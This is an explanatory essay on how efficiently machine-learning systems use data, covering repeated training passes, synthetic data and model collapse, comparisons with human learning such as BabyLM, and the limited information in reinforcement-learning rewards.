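The simplest way to get more out of a collection of text is to train on it more than once, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied in 2023. According to a LessWrong essay on sample efficiency, up to about four passes over the same text lower the loss almost as much as an equal number of fresh tokens would. Four passes take four times as much compute as one, so repetition reduces the amount of text needed but not the compute.

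Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With a model of 300 million parameters, the loss on new text fell for a number of passes and then rose. Adding parameters did not solve the problem either, since a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The formula that Muennighoff's team fitted implies instead that more passes always help, though by less and less. The team had also noticed overfitting, but removed most of the affected runs before fitting the formula.

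Kim and colleagues then found two remedies. The first is much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the loss followed a new scaling law that approaches 3.43 as the number of parameters grows to infinity. The lowest loss from the ordinary method was 3.75.

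The second remedy is to train several models on the same text and average their predictions. Each model starts from different random weights and is trained on the text in a different order, so each may pick up on different patterns. This worked better than putting all the parameters into one model. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than a single model would with infinitely many parameters.

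With both remedies and unlimited compute, the estimated loss is 3.17. The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, and 2.29 times as much to match stronger weight decay alone. These numbers rely on extrapolation to infinite models, but much of the gain appeared in models that the team trained. A group of five, with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text. The advantage remained about the same at up to 1.6 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of what frontier models use, and only extrapolation supports the claim that the advantage would persist at their scale.

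Training the group of five takes roughly 11,000 times as much compute as training a compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens, which would have about 10 million parameters and make one pass over the text. The largest models in this method make about 16 passes. Running the group also takes a lot of compute, but this can be reduced. Kim and colleagues used a group of eight models to generate text, then trained a single small model on that text and the original data. The small model kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage over the best ordinary model of its size.

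The team also tested the models' skills, but only after choosing its methods by their loss. On three standard tests, the best group of models beat the best model trained without the stronger weight decay by 9 per cent on average.

Another experiment started from Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and used together averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues report this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the eight models, because the 73-billion-token model was trained with the settings of an earlier study, while the team had improved its own. Better settings and repeated passes over the data alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion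 tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent.

These results go beyond the infinite-parameter calculation, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already included very large models. If the factor of 7 from unlimited parameters and the factor of 5 from better training could be multiplied, the total saving would be a factor of about 35, which is large but still far from thousands. This is only a rough guess, since the numbers come from different texts and very different scales.

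### Generating new text from old text

Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, try to use connections between documents instead of repeating the same text. For example, a research paper and the code that implements it express the same ideas in different forms. Ordinary training teaches a model little about such connections because the model predicts the next token in each document separately.

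In the method that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes, a search program first finds pairs of similar documents in the training collection. A model then learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Next, the model writes a new, related document for each one in the collection. Pretraining uses both the new documents and the originals. The new documents vary much more than paraphrases would. For example, given an article about a coffee shop, the model might write a guide to making espresso.

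Yang and colleagues tested this with a model of 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. According to the LessWrong essay, models of 3 and 6 billion parameters beat others that saw the same number of tokens but only repeated the original text. They achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times more unique text. The benefits of additional text diminish, so the first few-fold increase may supply much of that improvement, and the 60 per cent figure does not mean that the method replaces 12 times more text.

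The comparison used the same compute for both sides' final training run, but left out the compute the new method needed to find the pairs, train the model that writes the documents and generate the text. So this method, too, uses extra compute to save data.

### Training on patterns without words

One experiment reduced the need for both text and compute. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began by training language models on data that contained no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell at every step based on its neighbours. Here, small neural networks supplied the rules. Each training sequence came from a different random rule, so a model had to work out the rule from earlier states to predict the next one.

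The researchers left out patterns that were too simple or too chaotic, judged by how much a standard file-compression program could shrink them. They then trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of the remaining patterns, before normal training on human text and code. These models reached the same loss up to 1.6 times faster than models that had skipped the first stage, and their final perplexity was up to 6 per cent lower. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 6 per cent reduction corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.06.

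By the re-fitted formula, a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would otherwise need about 1.7 times more text to lower its loss by that much, so the two results agree reasonably well. The automaton data was only a small fraction of the total. The same amount of ordinary text could not have had this effect, since even an introductory stage of 1.6 billion tokens of web text, almost ten times as much, helped less.

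Training on automata probably helps because it gives the model constant practice in working out a hidden rule from context, even though automata contain no facts about the world. When the researchers reset the model's attention layers, which relate different parts of the input to each other, most of the benefit disappeared. A model still has to learn facts from text, so automata can replace only some of it. The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, and a frontier model may already get enough of this practice from its much larger collection of text and code.

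The LessWrong essay predicts that developers will first use up such improvements, which need little extra compute, and that further savings in data will increasingly require more compute. That seems likely if text remains scarce and compute keeps growing, because a developer who is short of text will accept a compute-heavy method that a developer with plenty of text would reject.

### Model collapse

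Training on generated text carries a risk called model collapse. If each model learns from the previous model's output, errors can build up and rare material can disappear. Kim and colleagues cite several papers on this, including one by Shumailov and others from 2024.

When each model in a chain trains only on the previous model's output, rare material can get lost even if every model learns its training text perfectly. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If it generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none mentions the disease. A new model trained only on these documents could not learn about it, and neither could any later model in the chain. Over many generations, more and more of the rare material would vanish.

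The standard reply is to keep the real text in the training data. If each new model still trains on the original documents, the disease remains in its data, however many generated documents are added. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did clearly better than the first, and about as well as the estimate for a single infinitely large model with strong weight decay.

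The generated text cannot contain more information about the world than the teacher had learned, but Kim and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, suggest why training on it still helps. On their account, the fresh model starts from different random weights, so it picks up some patterns from the real text that its teacher missed, and it learns the teacher's patterns from the generated text. In effect, it combines two models in one. Getting more out of the real text this way also takes more compute, both to generate the new text and to train on it.

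The experiment shows that collapse can be avoided, but its conditions were favourable. It covered a single generation of small models, and the researchers knew exactly which tokens were real. A developer who collects text from today's web does not know this, because people publish large amounts of generated text without labelling it. Older collections are safer, but they contain nothing about later events. Other researchers are also less certain about how much generated text helps. Kim and colleagues call a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and others the most optimistic earlier work, but note that it did not compare models with equal amounts of data or compute.

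## How does machine data use compare with human learning?

Language models appear to need far more data than people do, by a factor much larger than the reduction better training methods have achieved so far. How much of this gap would remain in a fair comparison depends on what counts as data and on what each learner knows at the start.

### Counting words

Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, according to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 for each of those words. A training set of 100 trillion tokens would raise the ratio to 500,000. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", the top of the range, since a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens. Converting tokens into words would lower all these ratios by perhaps a quarter.

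People also differ widely in how much language they hear and read. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that people hear at most about a million words a month. At that rate, a 20-year-old who also reads would have encountered roughly 400 million words. A child who grows up around little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20 without any reading.

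| Words met by age 20 | Ratio to 15 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (little talk, no reading) | 500,000 | 3.3 million |
| 200 million | 75,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million (much talk and reading) | 37,500 | 250,000 |

These ratios compare how much data each learner uses, but they don't measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different abilities. No person knows as many languages, legal systems and programming libraries as a leading model. Models also predict the next token better than people do, so no human reaches the loss that a model reaches after training on 15 trillion tokens. Frank adds that researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems, while they give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under equal conditions, because adults pass most tests designed for language models after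 encountering far less language.

### Driving and StarCraft

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. The robotaxi company Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, 330,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have supervised its driving software for about 10 billion miles, 17 million times as far.

The teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects move and how people behave. Patel counts all of this as training data and still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Tesla's mileage fits his figure. At 30 miles an hour, it equals 330 million hours of driving, about 3,700 times the roughly 90,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo's mileage equals only 6.7 million hours, about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although Waymo also trains on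 billions of simulated miles.

However, mileage is a poor measure of how much data a system needs. The companies did not necessarily train on every mile, and the cars kept adding miles after they had become competent. A robotaxi company also needs a much safer driver than a teenager who has just passed a test, and it takes many miles of driving to encounter rare dangers. The network must be small enough to fit in the car's computer, and a small network generally needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, for example, has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of four bits each.

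Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes an argument that does not depend on mileage. He says no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he reasons, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The memory limit in cars only partly answers this, since a network too big for a car could still show the ability in a data centre. But the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be, because the training would be expensive and a car maker could not put the resulting network in a car.

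In the strategy game StarCraft II, a person can become competitive in well under a year of play. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first trained on 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then practised against versions of itself until it reached Grandmaster, the top league. The published settings imply about 13,300 years of this practice across twelve learners trained in parallel, or about 1,100 years each. The comparison is uneven because Grandmaster is a higher level of skill than competitive play. It also leaves out what new players already know about armies, walls and shortages, and what they can learn from guides and other players.

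### Training on a child's share of words

A closer comparison gives a model about as many words as a child encounters and then tests what it has learned. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), these limits are based on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a 13-year-old has heard 26 to 91 million.

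The organisers supply transcribed speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may assemble their own collection. Since 2025, a model may go through its training text at most ten times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that the limit was set because dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and because unlimited passes favoured teams with more compute. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) had reported a strong correlation between compute and performance. With ten passes over 100 million words, a model still reads a billion words, five times as many as Patel's typical adult has encountered.

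Changes to the network or to its training task have generally worked best. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, combines next-token prediction with a fill-in-the-gap task in which the model can also use the words after the gap. The winner of Strict-Small in 2025 used a similar design and more often hid words that the model predicted poorly. Many entrants have arranged the training text from easy to hard, but manual orderings have not brought consistent gains.

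Progress between rounds has been uneven. In the Strict track, the 2025 winner averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT that the organisers had trained for comparison averaged 63.0. In the Strict-Small track, the winner averaged 58.3, narrowly ahead of the best GPT-BERT version at 57.3.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced an additional track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser's model, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), ranked first in that track when they submitted it, partly because of text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Using this text raised the score but weakens the comparison with children, because the large language model had trained on far more language than any child hears.

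The top model on the public Strict-Small leaderboard of 8 September 2026 averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The organisers decide the official awards separately. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* how their automated research system developed the model. Among other things, the system added compact restatements of the training text and hid nearby clues so that the model had to use information from earlier in a passage.

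### What the small models can and cannot do

These models are best at grammar. The main test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and their pooled judgement scores 96 per cent. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some models trained on 100 million words do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winning entries in 2023 beat the much more heavily trained Llama 2 on the challenge's own evaluation. Models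 can therefore learn most common grammar without training on trillions of words.

Rarer constructions are harder for language models to learn. For example, forming a question from "The man who is tall is happy" means moving the second "is" to the front, not the first. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance on tests of question formation. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

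Beyond grammar, performance drops steeply. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, compared four models at each size, two of which learned during training how to split words into pieces. The best score of the four on each test was:

| What the test measures | Random guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 68.8 | 78.2 |
| Basic world knowledge | 50.0 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
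| Which objects are in which box after several moves | 20.0 | 20.5 | 22.3 |
| Applying known properties to new concepts | 50.0 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
| Physical common sense | 37.5 | 35.3 | 40.2 |

The small models also lack in-context learning, the ability to learn from written instructions and examples without further training. Charpentier and colleagues considered using it to replace some of the further training in their evaluation, but found that models trained on so little data could not do it reliably. They cite a 2022 study by Olsson and others, in which the internal mechanism behind this ability appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times the language a person encounters by adulthood, yet a child who has heard far less can learn a new board game from an explanation.

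BabyLM is strong evidence that models trained with today's methods on as many words as a child encounters do not gain a child's abilities. It does not show that the full ratio of 75,000 is necessary, because it tests hardly any amounts of data between 100 million words and the trillions used for leading models. It also compares a model that learns only from text with a child who sees, touches and talks.

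### What people already know

The best evidence that the gap is partly an artefact is that people rarely start a task from nothing. Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured the effect of this prior knowledge in 2018 with a simple platform game. A new player usually assumes that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors. The researchers hid such cues, for example by drawing objects as plain blocks, covering the background with misleading textures or rotating the game by 90 degrees. When they masked the main visual cues to objects together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves. Most of these changes hardly affected a program that learned a smaller, related game from scratch, because it had never relied on the cues.

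Familiar cues therefore accounted for a factor of more than ten. Prior knowledge as a whole may account for much more, because even players of the hardest version knew that objects persist and how to steer a figure across a screen. The experiment doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of prior knowledge, but a factor of ten alone would explain little of a gap of thousands.

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people. Good assumptions can produce something close to human sample efficiency, at least in simple games. But because people supplied the concepts and the program did not use deep learning, the result does not show whether a neural network could learn equally useful concepts from experience, or how much experience that would take.

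Neural networks can acquire some useful assumptions from data, as pretrained language models do. These models can often pick up an invented notation from one example, as with the star, or use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. It is therefore fairer to compare pretraining with childhood, and a prompt with an adult's first lesson. This removes the most extreme ratios of machine to human data use for new tasks, but pretraining still involves tens of thousands of times more language than childhood.

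### The genome

Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network, in response to the idea that evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining before birth. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 750 megabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits. A model with 5 trillion parameters of one byte each is over 6,000 times larger. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, the genome has one bit for about every 17,000 of them.

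This means people do not inherit a finished set of weights, but a much smaller inheritance could still greatly reduce the data they need. At 69 examples per bit, as in the spam case, using one per cent of the genome, or 60 million bits, to rule out bad hypotheses would save about 4 billion examples. Nobody knows how many bits serve this purpose, and the brain does not learn by choosing from a list of hypotheses. The calculation shows only that the genome's size is not enough to determine how much data inheritance saves.

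Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which in a person might include drives such as curiosity. Frank describes a related theory, that infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events. Either could make early learning much faster, but evolution could not have prepared people specifically for driving, programming or StarCraft, which are too recent.

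### Senses and conversation

Children receive far more data than the words they hear. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in over 50 times as much data as a language model's training text. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits a second, but measurements in guinea pigs by Koch and colleagues (2006) suggest about 10. At that rate, allowing for overlap between the two eyes, a child receives about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds they are awake by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

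Patel converts a person's sensory experience up to adulthood into only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still be hundreds or thousands of times less data than a leading model is trained on. The two estimates differ so much because they treat repetition differently. When a child looks at the same wall, the eye sends a new signal every moment, but the child learns nothing new from most of it.

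Blind and deaf people provide a better test than either calculation. Byrnes roughly estimates that over 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data is visual. Without visual data, the 12-year-old's total falls from 15 times the model's training data to about one-seventh of it. Yet people born blind have the same general intelligence as others, and Byrnes says that deafblind people are just as competent wherever sight and hearing are not directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

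The amount that people see and hear therefore cannot be the main reason they learn efficiently. A small amount of physical experience may still be important, because blind people touch objects, move about and talk to others. Frank suggests that such experience gives words a concrete meaning, which a text-only model has to work out from other words.

He also suggests that children benefit from conversation, since adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. BabyLM has tested crude versions of both ideas. No entry that trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' models in 2024, and the only one in 2025 also fell short. The best entry that learned from a larger model's feedback averaged 54.4 on the language tasks in 2025, well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. Child-directed speech did not help reliably either. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million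 words from recordings of children's conversations scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. These failures may reflect the learning methods more than the data, because children may use cues in conversation that current networks cannot.

### The size of the brain

The brain has 100 trillion synapses, 20 times the number of parameters in a 5-trillion-parameter model, and larger networks need less data. One synapse may not correspond to one parameter, but the exact ratio hardly matters because, under the re-fitted scaling law, making a compute-optimal model larger can reduce the data it needs by a factor of at most about 7.

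Model size explains more of the gap between machine and human data use when the model is small. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens has used 80,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters words. An infinitely large model would need only 90 billion tokens to reach the same loss, which lowers the ratio to 450. This is a rough estimate, but even assuming infinite size leaves a ratio of several hundred.

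### The data for each further skill

Evolution, childhood experience and brain size might together explain why pretraining takes so much text, but not why a pretrained model still needs a large amount of data for each further skill. Patel points out that an educated person, by contrast, does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

AI developers pay specialists to write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The recruitment firms Mercor and Surge advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. Patel estimates that every skill takes at least hundreds of these experts and that the data industry's revenue is billions of dollars a year.

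This spending does not measure the minimum amount of data a model needs, because a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, which makes even a small gain in reliability worth buying more examples. Human experts also take years to become reliable. A direct test would teach an educated adult and a pretrained model the same course in a skill new to both, and count the examples each needs to reach the same standard. Patel's figures do not come from such a test, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

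The cause of the difference in data use is also uncertain. People can remember a single example and return to it months later, whereas a network may need many exposures to a fact before gradient descent stores it in the weights. People also look for information they lack and get corrections to their own mistakes, while a model trained on an expert's solution learns only from the expert's work. Reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on its own attempts, but usually requires a great many of them.

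## How much does learning by trial and error cost?

Reinforcement learning needs the most experience when a program starts with random weights. The best-known game-playing programs learned this way, and they needed from several weeks to tens of thousands of years of playing time. A pretrained language model can improve at a task after a few thousand attempts, but each attempt may run to a million tokens and provide only a pass or a fail as feedback.

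### Learning games from nothing

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a network that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and the score. DQN estimates how many points will follow from each possible joystick move. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally makes a random one, which may be better. It trains on a store of recent play, so it can learn from the same moment more than once. DeepMind trained a fresh copy for each of 49 games, with about 38 days of playing time per game. The professional tester whose scores were used for human comparison had practised each game for about two hours.

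AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in its full training run. At an hour a game, that is about 5,000 years of chess. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. By then it had played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years and had learned only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Researchers can reach such totals only in simulation. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained an agent on 135 billion frames of Craftax, a survival game for testing RL. A person who took ten actions a second would need over 400 years to see that many. The agent scored 54.0 per cent, while the best earlier result was 20.6 per cent after 4 billion frames. The team wanted to make the best use of compute and deliberately did not try to limit the number of frames.

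The skills learned through all this practice were narrow. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that training DeepMind's Atari system on one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. DeepMind had hoped the system would carry over what it learned from one game to the next.

### Practising inside a learned model

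Outside a simulator, every attempt takes real time and may break something. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the need for data as the obstacle that keeps reinforcement learning's success in simulated environments from carrying over to real ones. One remedy is a world model, a network that learns to predict the result of each action. The program can then practice mostly on the model's predictions.

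EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, works in a cycle. One network compresses the current screen into a list of numbers. Another takes this list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and the points gained. By repeating this prediction, the program can look several moves ahead without playing them in the game. A search compares the predicted outcomes and chooses a move, which the program then makes in the real game. The program then trains its networks to bring the predicted list closer to the list for the screen that followed, and its initial estimate of a good move closer to the search's choice. Old experience stays useful because the program can search it again with an improved model.

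The standard test for such programs, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, and the console shows 60 frames a second, so this is just under two hours of play, about a five-hundredth of what DQN had. Researchers compare scores across games with the formula

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A program that plays at random scores 0, and one that matches the human tester scores 1. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. A few very high scores can raise the average, so the median is a better guide to a typical game. A median of 1.29 means the program beat the tester on at least half the games after roughly the same amount of practice, even though it started without knowing what a ball or a wall does.

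Some games take more than two hours to learn. In Private Eye, where the player has to travel a long way between rewards, programs trained under this limit have typically scored almost nothing. A world model does little to help a program find good moves if the program has never received a reward.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 (2025) to play Minecraft without any practice in the game itself. They trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by RL inside the world model, with rewards predicted from the recordings. In tests in the real game, the agent mined a diamond, which requires making a long series of tools and taking about 20,000 actions, in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed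 for a diamond, in about 29 per cent.

The world model's memory covers less than ten seconds of video, so a cave may change shape while the agent is looking away. The recordings also came from people who already knew how to play and had done the exploring that an agent learning alone would have had to do. Dreamer 4 would have had far less to learn from if none of them had known how to find iron.

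### What a pass or a fail can teach

RL for language models usually uses neither a world model nor search. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common method in which the model writes 16 attempts at the same problem and a program marks each one 1 or 0. The advantage of an attempt is its mark minus the group's average. If four of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. After some rescaling, a gradient step makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely.

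This method does not identify which of an attempt's thousands of tokens made the difference. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, 85 per cent of groups contain no successful attempt.

Ord's argument puts a number on how little such a reward can teach. When p is the probability of success, a pass or fail carries on average

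−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides an average of one bit of information if half of all attempts succeed, and less otherwise. If 1 per cent succeed, the average is about 0.08 bits, since an expected failure provides almost no information. By contrast, Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

Attempts by reasoning models are long. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and a later version used 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a million tokens is realistic. Processing a token takes roughly the same compute in both kinds of training, so the comparison is:

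| | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30,000 bits | 3 million bits |
| One RL episode, 50% success | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One RL episode, 1% success | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Pretraining's advantage at 50% success | 30,000 times | 3 million times |
| Pretraining's advantage at 1% success | about 370,000 times | about 37 million times |

These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that a higher limit does not guarantee more learning. Partial credit could also raise the limit for RL, though he doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it.

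Ord's figure of 3 bits per token needs a larger correction. The re-fitted scaling law gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, or 2.85 bits per token, which is close to Ord's figure. But even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 2.62 bits, so only about 0.23 bits per token were left to learn at the end of Chinchilla's training. At 0.23 bits per token, pretraining's advantage over an RL episode that yields one bit falls to about 2,300 times for an episode of 10,000 tokens and 230,000 times for one of a million. These figures are rough, because rewards also contain noise when an attempt succeeds by luck, but the gap is still very large.

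Patel adds a second factor. He writes the information gained per unit of compute as a product:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long episodes reduce the number of samples per FLOP. Patel argues that for most of training, each sample is also less informative. In his simplest case, the answer to a question is a single token. In pretraining the model is given the right answer, which provides −log₂ p bits if the model assigned that answer probability p, while in RL it is told only whether its own guess was right.

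| Probability of the right answer | Seeing the answer | Seeing only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

RL does better in the last row, but a model has to reach that level of success first. Under the usual power laws, raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from 1 to 10 per cent. A model that began with RL would therefore spend most of its training in the range where rewards are almost uninformative. This also helps to explain AlphaZero's success. A player that faces a copy of itself wins about half the time at every level of skill, so its games stay informative throughout training.

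### Few bits, well aimed

RL often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Strong gains can appear after ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, made this point in July 2026 in reply to an argument he had at first found convincing. If information were all that mattered, as that argument assumes, RL should hardly work on language models.

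Millidge's explanation is that the two methods' bits concern different things. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, including the wording of forum comments, and only a tiny part of this has to do with solving, say, an equation. RL provides few bits, but all of them concern success at the task. Lu and colleagues made the more general point in 2021 that an agent needs information only to get more reward.

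He also cites a comparison between RL and training a model to reproduce its own successful attempts token by token. Such imitation gives the model feedback on every token, as in pretraining. It usually helps less than RL on the same kind of attempts, even though it provides more bits of feedback by a simple count. However, part of the difference may arise because imitation doesn't use the failed attempts.

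Ten steps can also involve a lot of practice. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, each step uses 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, so ten steps take 7,680 attempts and up to about 110 million tokens. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained for 200 steps of 8,192 attempts, or about 1.6 million attempts in all, which is more than any student makes. Millidge's examples show that RL can be quick compared with pretraining, but it still needs far more practice than a person does.

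Ord and Patel disagree with Millidge less than it seems. They accept that information about success is worth more than information about random web text, and he accepts that an RL episode provides very little information. All three conclude that RL depends on a base model that already succeeds some of the time. Millidge says that RL can solve only tasks that are a few bits away from what the base model does, and could not teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage between pretraining and RL that trains the model on text resembling the desired behaviour until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful.

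They also agree that RL teaches narrowly. Ord expects fewer surprise abilities like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, because pretraining covered thousands of topics that nobody had in mind, whereas RL covers the tasks that developers choose. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, partly support him. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other worse, so improvement in mathematics was a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

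### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues proposed a scaling law for RL on language models after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip). With the same model and the same training problems, performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 0.21, A is 0.61, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours, the success rate will be about 0.25, 0.41, 0.57 and 0.61 after 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 GPU-hours. The last tenfold increase takes 450,000 more GPU-hours and adds only about 0.03 before rounding.

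In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This is useful, but it extends the curve by only a factor of two.

The ceiling depends on the training method. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the weights run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disrupts training. The added precision removed most of this mismatch. Other popular techniques, such as arranging the problems by difficulty, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that led at small scale fell behind at large scale.

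The ceiling A therefore depends on the particular combination of method, model and problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and the team measured success only on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. A run that levels off at 0.61 has reached the limit of one recipe, and better engineering or harder problems may allow further progress.

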